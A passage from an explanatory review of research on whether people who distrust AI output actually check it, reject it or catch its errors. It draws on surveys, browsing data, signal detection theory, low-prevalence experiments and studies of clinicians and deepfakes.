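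But trusting employees also tended to know more about AI and to have benefited more from it. Their trust correlated at between 0.23 and 0.45 with AI knowledge, skill and training, and at 0.53 with benefits. If the coefficients are on the same scale as correlations, and trust correlates at 0.40 with literacy, the overall correlation between trust and critical engagement would be roughly:

−0.24 + (0.41 × 0.40) + (0.21 × 0.53) ≈ 0.04

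The first term is the direct link with trust. The other two almost exactly cancel it out, and they arise because trusting employees know more about AI and benefit more from it. Distrust may therefore encourage checking among people who know equally much about AI, but an employer who picks the most distrustful applicants gets no more checking, because those applicants also tend to know less about AI. This might explain why Pyae found so little.

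Experience of errors may matter more than general distrust. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had trouble with unreliable or poorly supported output, 91.5 per cent said they verify AI output, compared with 80.8 per cent of other users. However, the checking could come first, since people who check more will find more errors.

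### Clicks and browsing records

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked during March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in another 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary.

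Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Among those who had seen AI summaries, 46 per cent said they had little or no trust in the information, and 6 per cent said they trusted it a lot.

We can't tell from these results whether people who distrust the summaries check them, because the survey and the browsing data come from different panels. Nobody knows which of the 900 people were distrustful, and those who were could have made nearly all of the clicks or hardly any.

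The two sets of figures put a rough upper limit on how often distrustful people clicked. Suppose they made up 46 per cent of the tracked group and of its visits. If they also made every click, they would have clicked on a cited source in about 2 per cent of their visits (1 ÷ 0.46) and on any link in about 20 per cent (9 ÷ 0.46). The limits would be higher if distrustful people did a smaller share of the searches that produce summaries.

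Not clicking the links doesn't make these people inconsistent. They may have ignored the summary, already known the answer, or not cared whether it was right. Some may have checked it with another search, which Pew Research Center counted as continuing to search Google. Pew reran the searches in April to see which pages had summaries, so some people may have seen a different summary or none.

The low click rate doesn't contradict what people say about checking either. The tracked adults came across an average of about 14 AI summaries each during the month. At a click rate of 1 per cent, the average person would open a cited source about once every seven months, and someone who does that can truthfully say they check "sometimes". A Morning Consult (2025) poll of 2,208 US adults is also compatible with the browsing data. Only 10 per cent said they always look at the AI summary alone, but scrolling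 down to the ordinary results without opening one doesn't show up in a list of visited pages.

Checking was also uncommon in a small study where people were told to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22 per cent and clicking on about 12 per cent. Their satisfaction with most systems was above 4 out of 5. The researchers describe a "trust gap", but they measured satisfaction, not trust, and mouse movements show less of what people look at than eye tracking would.

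### Trust and checking in the same people

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closer to testing whether distrust leads to checking. Earlier researchers had asked participants whether they used outside sources, but Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record every page participants opened while answering the six questions. Some participants looked elsewhere regardless of the question, and others never did. Participants' existing opinions, including their trust in chatbots, predicted checking better than anything about the chatbot's answer did.

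This suggests that checking is partly a habit people bring to the task. A reviewer who checks everything will at least look at the wrong figures, which a more selective reviewer may skip. But people answered these trust questions after the task, so checking may have lowered their trust.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. The researchers showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations and recorded whether they checked the citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Distrust may have led them to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust, since anyone who opened a random citation would have found that it didn't support the answer.

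Clicks can even be a sign of trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment with search results, people who reported more trust in generative AI clicked more on AI results but spent less time on them. Someone may open a link to test an answer, or because they like the answer and want to read more, and a count of clicks can't distinguish the two.

None of these researchers compared how often people said they check AI output with a record of the same people's behaviour. The closest evidence comes from people who contradicted themselves within one questionnaire. Some participants told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify AI output, but also admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. One person told Kelley and colleagues that company policy required them to check every response, but then described using another tool to check those "that seem suspect".

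### Over-reporting

People tend to overstate behaviour that others approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In 1993, the sociologist Kirk Hadaway and colleagues compared Americans' reported church attendance with actual counts, and estimated that attendance was about half what polls suggested. Checking AI output is also seen as responsible, and admitting that you don't check can sound lazy or gullible. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may have under-reported their careless use of AI, even though the survey was anonymous.

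Some people over-report checking without trying to look good. They may remember looking up one answer and forget that they accepted twenty others unchecked. The order of the questions can also encourage people to say they check. Kelley and colleagues asked whether people check just after asking how often AI gets facts wrong or makes things up, which may have made "no" seem a foolish answer.

If everyone exaggerated their checking equally, the surveys would overstate how common checking is but would still show correctly whether distrustful people do more of it. But distrustful people may exaggerate more, because someone who has just said they distrust AI would sound inconsistent if they admitted they don't check it. This would make distrust look like a better predictor of checking than it is, and could account for part of the link that Gillespie and colleagues found.

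### Programmers and office workers

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that many developers use AI assistants despite doubting their accuracy. It argues that accepting generated code is different from trusting it. A developer may accept a suggestion as a draft to test and rewrite.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports that developers often followed a "trust but verify" sequence, in which they generated code with AI, compared it with the task and modified it. The edits show that they didn't just paste in the AI's output, but someone can rename a variable without noticing that the code is wrong. Developers were more likely to accept suggestions when a task was either very familiar or very unfamiliar to them. They could probably judge code for familiar tasks at a glance, and may have had little basis for rejecting code for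 unfamiliar ones.

Programmers can also run the code, a quick check that the emissions reviewer lacks. This exposes many mistakes straight away, but code with a security hole may still run without errors.

One developer in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said they didn't trust an AI answer enough to "hang my reputation on it" and would always look for confirmation elsewhere. Another had less confidence that colleagues who used AI heavily understood their own code. These are self-reports, so they show why developers think they check, but not how often they do.

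In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report regular critical engagement with AI (53 per cent against 40 per cent). They were also more likely to report using it carelessly or inappropriately (63 per cent against 46 per cent), even after the researchers accounted for how often they used it. Trained employees may be better at recognising both kinds of behaviour in themselves. People can also be careful with one piece of work and careless with the next, particularly under time pressure. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues in which office workers described checking AI output but said that lack of time limited how critically they could think.

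### Why doubters skip the check

Lack of time was a common reason for not checking. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one person told Kelley and colleagues, and another blamed laziness. An interviewee told Warren and colleagues that they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush. Someone could skip checking for any of these reasons without trusting the answer much.

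Others said their tasks weren't important enough to need checking, because they used AI for entertainment or for questions where a mistake would do no harm. People who did check often said they were responsible for the results, were sending them to a client, or didn't want to look stupid. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 per cent said they double-check when the subject is important or the stakes are high, and 52 per cent said they do so before passing information on.

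These reasons can make it sensible for a doubter to skip a check. If checking would reveal any error, it is worth the effort when:

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a cook thinks AI is wrong one time in five and asks it for a substitute ingredient. A bad suggestion would waste five minutes. Checking takes two minutes but would save only one on average (0.2 × 5), so it isn't worthwhile. An analyst who thinks AI is wrong only one time in fifty uses it for a client's report, where an error would waste a working day, or 480 minutes. A two-minute check would save 9.6 minutes on average (0.02 × 480). The analyst trusts AI much more than the cook but has a better reason to check.

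Distrust raises only a person's estimate of how likely an error is. It has little effect on whether they check when the stakes are very low, and they may check even without it when the stakes are very high. It should matter most in between, when they are unsure whether checking is worth the trouble.

A mistake may also harm someone other than the person who skipped the check. Emissions reviewers without a bonus earned the same fee however many errors they missed. A reviewer paid this way has little to gain from checking carefully, even if a wrong figure would be expensive for the company.

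### Errors that look right

Many people save time by checking only answers that look wrong. Eleven per cent of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they know. In Ryser and colleagues' study, one participant said they check only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another said they follow their gut instinct. Warren and colleagues asked how strongly people agree that they don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false. The average rating was 3.12 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale.

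This works for errors that look odd, such as a misspelt figure or an emissions total with three digits too many, but not for plausible ones, such as an emissions figure from the wrong year, which no one will notice without finding the right column. If only two of ten wrong readings look odd, a reviewer who checks only the odd-looking ones will catch at most two. More distrust would help only if it led the reviewer to check ordinary-looking readings as well.

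An experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) suggests that people can't easily tell which AI answers need checking. With ordinary AI answers, participants were not clearly more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. One display that showed the AI's uncertainty helped them direct their checks, but they still clicked on links for only 20 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 12 per cent of right ones.

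Kelley and colleagues worry that people who check only suspicious results won't check answers whose only errors are hard to spot. They add that people may become either more or less inclined to check as AI's mistakes become rarer or subtler. If obvious mistakes disappear first, people who check only when an answer looks wrong will check less often, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones they can't see.

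Even people who check may gain little from it. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each used web search, a chatbot or both for four tasks. The correlation between verifying in at least one way and ending with the right answer was 0.03, though 88 search sessions may well be too few to detect a modest benefit. Some participants knew they had been careless. One admitted to not reading carefully enough but accepted the answer anyway.

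## Better detection or more rejection

A distrustful reviewer who catches more errors may be better at telling wrong output from right, or may simply reject more output of both kinds. Psychologists separate these possibilities with *signal detection theory*. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Based on the available data, distrust seems mostly to make people reject more, although the sceptics in the emissions experiment were probably also slightly better at judging the readings.

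### Doubt, sensitivity and threshold

Suppose every AI reading causes the emissions reviewer some amount of doubt. Wrong readings cause more doubt on average, but some wrong readings cause less doubt than some correct ones. The theory assumes that doubt follows a bell curve for correct readings and another bell curve, of the same width but with a higher average, for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects any reading that causes more doubt than their threshold.

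Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right readings from wrong ones. With a threshold halfway between the curves, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 handles 69 per cent of readings correctly, and one with a d′ of 3 handles 93 per cent.

Nobody can observe the doubt itself, but researchers can work out d′ from how often a person rejects each kind of reading. They use the function z, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If the threshold lies a distance *t* above the centre of the curve for right readings, then z is −*t* for the share of right readings rejected and d′ − *t* for the share of wrong ones. Subtracting one from the other removes *t*:

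d′ = z(share of wrong output rejected) − z(share of right output rejected)

If distrust leads reviewers to look up the correct cell in the table, the curves move apart and d′ rises. If it only makes them more willing to press "Incorrect", *t* falls, d′ stays the same, and they reject more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones.

### An invented example

The two reviewers below are invented. One is sceptical of AI and the other is enthusiastic about it.

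| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 70% | 60% |
| Right outputs rejected | 30% | 21% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.52 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.05 | 0.25 − (−0.81) ≈ 1.05 |
| Threshold (*t*) | 0.52 | 0.81 |

They are equally good at telling wrong output from right, but the sceptic needs less doubt before rejecting something.

Which of them is more accurate depends on the error rate. The sceptic correctly handles 70 per cent of both wrong and right outputs, so their accuracy is 70 per cent at any error rate. The enthusiast correctly handles 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 79 per cent of right ones. When four in seven outputs are wrong, as in the emissions experiment, the enthusiast's accuracy is 68 per cent, so the sceptic does better. When 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, the enthusiast's accuracy is 78 per cent, so the enthusiast does better.

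To find the break-even point, call the error rate *p*. The sceptic gains 10 percentage points on wrong outputs and loses 9 on right ones, so the two reviewers are equally accurate when:

0.10 × *p* = 0.09 × (1 − *p*)
*p* = 0.09 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 47%

The sceptic is more accurate only if nearly half of the AI's outputs are wrong, and few organisations would keep using such a system.

But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and they rarely do equal harm. A false rejection may waste a few minutes while someone looks up a figure again, whereas a missed error may end up in a published report. In 1,000 outputs with a 5 per cent error rate, the sceptic catches 35 of the 50 errors and the enthusiast catches 30. The sceptic also rejects 285 correct outputs, about 85 more than the enthusiast. The five extra catches justify the 85 extra false rejections only if a missed error does at least 17 times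 as much harm as a false rejection. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would have to do about 89 times as much harm.

An employer could also accept everything unread, or reject everything and have people redo the work. The next table shows the cheapest choice at a 5 per cent error rate, ignoring the reviewers' wages.

| Cost of a missed error, relative to a false rejection | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
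| Less than 7 times | Accept everything |
| 7 to 17 times | Use the enthusiast |
| 17 to 44 times | Use the sceptic |
| More than 44 times | Reject everything and redo it |

Even when missed errors have serious consequences, the sceptic is the best choice only within a certain range. Beyond it, even a sceptical reviewer is too unreliable if they miss 30 per cent of errors.

### What the experiments favour

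In the emissions experiment, the more sceptical half of reviewers seems to have been somewhat better at telling wrong readings from right ones, but also rejected more of both. In approximate rates based on Beck's thesis, the sceptical half rejected 71 per cent of wrong readings and 33 per cent of right ones (d′ = 0.99), while the more favourable half rejected 64 and 31 per cent (d′ = 0.85). If the favourable half had matched the sceptics' 71 per cent just by lowering their threshold for rejection, they would have rejected about 38 per cent of right readings, compared with the sceptics' 33 per cent.

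That calculation treats all the readings as equally difficult, but most of the false rejections probably came from the BlackBerry table. If we allow for this, a lower threshold alone would produce a gap of about 5 percentage points in false rejections. The actual gap was 2 or 3 points, though with only three correct readings per person, chance could have moved it by about 2 or 3 points in either direction. The sceptics probably judged the readings slightly better and were also readier to reject them, but a lower threshold could still explain the whole difference.

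Careful work can also look like a lower threshold for calling something an error. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but rejected more correct readings. They suggest that people who look at a table longer may start to see errors that aren't there or mark uncertain figures as wrong to be safe.

In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, less trusting people rejected more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones, which more clearly suggests a lower threshold for rejecting answers. The two experiments' results may differ because checking was easier in the emissions experiment. The emissions reviewers had the table in front of them, so they could often resolve a doubt in seconds. The chatbot users had to search for the answers to obscure questions, and many of them didn't.

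Few researchers report sensitivity and threshold for people with different attitudes. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin come close in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave 120 students a difficult 30-question quiz with help from a simulated chatbot, which was wrong on nine questions. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, trusted the chatbot less than civilian students did, by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but the two groups didn't clearly differ in sensitivity or threshold. Students with a politely worded chatbot had slightly higher sensitivity and were more reluctant to accept its answers, even though they trusted it about as much as other students did.

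This is weak evidence that distrust makes no difference, because the groups' trust differed by less than half a standard deviation. Even if trust correlated at 0.25 with the threshold, the resulting difference between the groups' thresholds would be much too small to detect with 120 people.

The published sensitivity scores also look too high. Pak and colleagues report that students with the neutral chatbot accepted its right answers at a rate of 0.64 and its wrong answers at 0.25, and got 68 per cent of the quiz right. For all three figures to hold, the students must have done better on questions the chatbot got wrong than on those it got right. The rates make more sense as shares of all 30 questions. In that case, the students accepted about 91 per cent of right answers and 83 per cent of wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart.

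The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found eleven studies of medical AI in which researchers measured people's attitudes beforehand. People with negative attitudes were less likely to agree with the AI, but none of the studies tested whether attitudes affected performance, so they don't show whether distrustful people judge AI better.

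*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports on 146 people whose first judgement about how urgently a patient needed care differed from the AI's. Following the AI's advice correlated at 0.35 with trust in it, −0.19 with distrust of it, and only 0.07 with general propensity to trust. Distrustful people may have rejected advice more readily whether or not it was right, or, if much of the advice was wrong, they may have been better at judging it.

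*The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* measured how believing an answer came from ChatGPT changed how often people accepted it and how accurately they judged it. Neither trust in AI nor general attitude to AI clearly predicted either change. But the paper's statistics imply a sample of only about 100 people, which would detect a correlation of 0.15 about a third of the time.

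### When the AI is the better judge

People can also make worse judgements by rejecting an AI's output. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident were true. With each account, participants saw a simulated AI lie detector's verdict on a slider from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and they answered on an identical slider. The detector was right 54 per cent of the time for some participants and 89 per cent for others, and the researchers told each group how accurate its detector was.

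The more confident the detector was, the further people moved from its verdict, especially when it classified the writer's statement as a lie. On a 100-point scale, they adjusted its "lie" verdicts by an average of 19 points towards "truth", and its "truth" verdicts by only 5 points towards "lie".

The researchers measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen true account would get a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect judgement scores 1. Like d′, this measure doesn't depend on how readily a person calls an account a lie. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored only 0.76. If they had only been more reluctant to call accounts lies, their score would have stayed at 0.90. With the inaccurate detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

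People's beliefs about the AI did predict how much they disagreed with it. Those who thought they judged better than the detector moved further from its verdicts (correlation 0.34), and so did those who thought the average human judged better (0.29). But participants answered these questions after the task, and someone who had just overruled the detector several times might conclude that they were the better judge. Loconte and colleagues don't report whether these beliefs predicted how well people told lies from truths.

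The effect of the detector's confidence may also come partly from the slider. A person who ignored the detector and always answered near the middle would be furthest from its most confident verdicts. And people may hesitate to call a stranger a liar, which they don't have to do when they reject an emissions figure.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out when resisting advice helps. Its model covers people who have an answer of their own before they consider the AI's:

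final accuracy = *H* × *A* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × share of wrong advice rejected + (1 − *H*) × *A* × share of right advice accepted

Suppose a person working without help is right 70 per cent of the time (*H* = 0.70), the AI is right 95 per cent of the time (*A* = 0.95), and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI alone will be right in 28.5 per cent of cases (0.30 × 0.95), and the person alone in 3.5 per cent (0.70 × 0.05). Cases where the person should accept the AI's answer are therefore about eight times as common as cases where they should keep their own. If the two are equally accurate, both kinds of case are equally common, and the person gains nothing by favouring either answer. Someone more accurate than the AI may do better by resisting its advice.

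People do little better than guessing at detecting lies, so overruling an accurate detector was likely to reduce accuracy. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in which people could adjust or overrule a program that detected lies with 69 per cent accuracy. Their changes brought its accuracy down to chance. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

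### Rare errors

More than half of the scored readings in the emissions experiment were wrong. AI tools in everyday use usually make far fewer errors, and research on searching images suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target in pictures. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. That rise of 23 percentage points is about three times the gap in missed errors between the sceptical and favourable emissions reviewers.

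The low-prevalence effect comes from a shift in people's thresholds. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the evidence people needed before reporting one rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity didn't clearly change (0.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.80. Experienced searchers, including radiologists and airport security staff, are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

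Feedback after every decision makes the shift larger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing, so they may learn to expect nothing. Something similar may have happened in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where some people accepted a chatbot's first wrong answer after learning that it had been right four times.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average. Taking a majority vote made this slightly worse. If each person has a chance *q* of catching an error, and they judge independently, the chance that at least two out of three will catch it is:

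*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

The majority's catch rate is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below 50 per cent. Emissions reviewers caught 31 per cent of the figures that broke a reporting rule. If three of them voted on such a figure, the majority would catch it about 23 per cent of the time.

In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, Epping and colleagues shifted people's thresholds for calling cells cancerous. One picture in three came with feedback, and 20 per cent of the remaining pictures showed cancerous cells. When 20 per cent of the feedback pictures also showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of cancerous cells. When half of the feedback pictures did, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

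Asking people for probabilities reduced misses while keeping false alarms low. The researchers averaged nine people's estimates for each picture and corrected them using pictures with known answers. The group then missed about 9 per cent of cancerous cells, compared with 28 per cent when people cast ordinary yes-or-no votes. It raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of healthy cells.

If checking AI output works like these tasks, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as AI improves, but fewer errors will get through in total. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of 500 errors if half the outputs were wrong, and three of 10 if 1 per cent were wrong. An organisation that tests its reviewers on material full of errors may find that they miss 7 per cent and wrongly rely on them to do as well when errors are rare.

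A sceptical reviewer starts with a lower threshold for rejecting outputs, which might offset part of the low-prevalence effect. But sceptics who see hundreds of correct outputs in a row might become as reluctant to reject one as everyone else. None of these researchers compared sceptics with enthusiasts at different error rates.

### When to choose sceptical reviewers

The real sceptics in the emissions experiment made fewer extra false rejections for each extra error they caught than the invented sceptic did. At their rates, sceptics are more accurate if the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, sceptics are the better choice when a missed error does at least seven times as much harm as a false rejection, which must be true of many figures in published accounts. These estimates assume that the sceptics' advantage stays the same when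 errors are rare.

Choosing sceptics therefore makes most sense where missed errors have serious consequences, a second look takes little time, and reviewers can find the right answer themselves. It makes less sense where the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, as in the lie-detection task, or where each rejection causes a long delay.

Beck and colleagues suggest measuring attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group of reviewers, rather than hiring only sceptics. If that isn't possible, they suggest using a large and diverse group. They also warn that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems.

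An employer who tests applicants with planted errors should include enough correct outputs to reveal people who reject everything. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* suggests that such differences between people carry over to rare targets. But the test would have to be long. With 50 wrong and 50 correct outputs, a d′ of 1.05 has a margin of error of about 0.5. That is precise enough to separate a poor reviewer from an excellent one, but not to detect a difference as small as that between the emissions sceptics and enthusiasts.

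Employers should give more weight to sensitivity than to the threshold in such a test, because the threshold is easier to change later. They can make a reviewer more willing to reject output by putting more errors into the feedback, as Epping and colleagues did. But a reviewer who can't tell a wrong figure from a right one will then reject more of both.

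## Following advice that one says one doubts

To catch an AI's error, a reviewer who doubts the answer must also reject it, and many people don't. In experiments with doctors, nurses and members of the public, wrong advice affected people's decisions even when they rated it poorly, and videos did so even when people believed they were fake. But it is often unclear whether the people who voiced doubt were the ones who accepted the error. It can also be sensible for people to follow a source they doubt if they have no better answer.

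### Doctors who rated AI advice lower

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the suggestions came from an AI called CHEST-AI and told others that they came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing as accurately as experts in the field. Every doctor saw six right suggestions and two wrong ones.

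For each case, the doctors rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it had the AI label. Among the other doctors, the gap was 0.22 points, which could be due to chance.

Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a person made no clear difference to the diagnoses. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors about 38 points more often.

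| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one of the two | 44% | 41% |
| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |

These shares imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 62 per cent. Given the accuracy gaps, radiologists must have rejected roughly 10 per cent of the right diagnoses and the other doctors roughly 25 per cent. The radiologists were much better at telling right advice from wrong (a d′ of about 1.3, against 0.4). They also thought less of AI advice, but their training is a far more likely reason for the difference.

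The experiment rules out a large effect of the label, but not a small one. If the labels were evenly split, about 69 radiologists saw each label and each judged two wrong diagnoses, giving the comparison a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A half-point gap in ratings should change acceptance by less than that. The change would be about 5 percentage points if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.25 points and were as closely linked to acceptance as trust was among the dermatologists described earlier. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the rating gap may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists really thought.

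The doctors also reported their general attitude to AI, which didn't clearly predict which of them followed wrong advice. This is a weak test because many of the doctors believed their advice came from a human.

In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors only correct advice. Labelling the advice as AI made almost no difference to radiologists' ratings (0.02 points), so their low opinion of AI advice in the first experiment may not be stable. Doctors with a better general attitude to AI rated the advice higher but were no more accurate. Since all the advice was correct, doctors who disliked AI evidently didn't reject much more good advice than the others. The follow-up didn't test whether they would have caught more errors.

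### Nurses and radiographers

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine doctors 21 invented cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected about 16 per cent of the right ones, or 13 per cent excluding cases where time ran out before they decided.

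It is tempting to conclude that people accepted advice they distrusted, but the same averages could arise if nobody did. Suppose that people who accept a recommendation always rate it 2.3 points higher than people who reject it, whether or not it is right. Participants accepted 84 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, so the average rating would be higher for the right ones by:

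(0.84 − 0.50) × 2.3 ≈ 0.78

That is almost exactly the gap Choudhury and colleagues found. In this example, everyone who accepted a wrong recommendation trusted it as much as a right one, and all the low ratings came from people who rejected it. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it. They contrast the high acceptance with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, and suggest that specialists judging images in their own field may behave differently from nurses judging short written cases.

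Qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, trusted an AI less than radiography students did, and they did resist its errors better. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 12 of 21 examinations. During the task, students rated their trust in the AI at 3.5 out of 5 and qualified radiographers at 3.0. Wrong AI output lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Correct output raised both groups' accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

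The AI's errors thus reduced the qualified radiographers' accuracy less, and its right answers helped them just as much, which suggests better judgement rather than a general readiness to reject its advice. Distrust is an unlikely cause, because the two groups' trust was almost the same before the task (4.1 and 3.9). The qualified radiographers may have come to trust the AI less because they noticed more of its mistakes. Each participant saw only three examinations, and the differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance.

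### Students who would rather ask a chatbot

Embarrassment can lead people to use a source they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students thought aloud as they chose between paired explanations of electrical engineering, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some of the explanations were wrong. The researchers first hid the sources, then showed labels that were either correct or swapped.

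The students called AI shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, and they trusted teaching assistants and lecturers more. Yet they said they asked AI more often, because asking a person might make them look incompetent. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but could use it without anyone judging them, and said, "I use it way more than I probably should". Another called AI "terrible at math" but had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

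Interviews can reveal such reasons, but eight people recruited through class forums and referrals can't show how common they are. The researchers conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, but testing this would require a much larger sample. They also measured reliance by students' stated preferences, not by how often students used AI or accepted its errors. A student who asks a chatbot for help may still reject its answer.

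### Videos that people believed were fake

The best evidence that the same person can doubt something and still be influenced by it comes from research on deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Afterwards, everyone said whether they thought the person was guilty, why, and whether they thought the video was fake.

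The table shows how many people judged the person guilty because of the video's content. In the comparison video, background noise covered the confession. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

| | Comparison video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, warned and believed it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 12% | – | 54% |
| Experiment 2 | 10% | 86% | 45% |
| Experiment 3 | – | 88% | 50% |

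People who believed the video was fake were influenced by it much less, but about half of them still relied on it. The groups in the last column are small (52, 47 and 30 people), and they include anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession is only possibly fake still has some reason to suspect the person shown confessing.

The fictional setting is a more serious problem. The official didn't exist, so participants had to judge a fictional person from a video that was fake even within the story. Some may have treated the official like a film character, who is guilty within the story if the film shows the crime. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out, although none of the participants' written explanations showed this confusion.

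People can also believe a label and reasonably ignore it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy proposals. Of the people who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the messages changed their views or how accurate they thought the messages were. An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, unlike a confession that never took place, which is no evidence of guilt.

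### Why doubted advice still has influence

One possible reason is *anchoring*, in which a suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it even if they doubt it. Gaube and colleagues propose that the suggested diagnosis acted as an anchor, and that doctors then looked for features on the X-ray that fitted it. Their experiment can't confirm this because it had no group without advice, and some doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have got the case wrong on their own.

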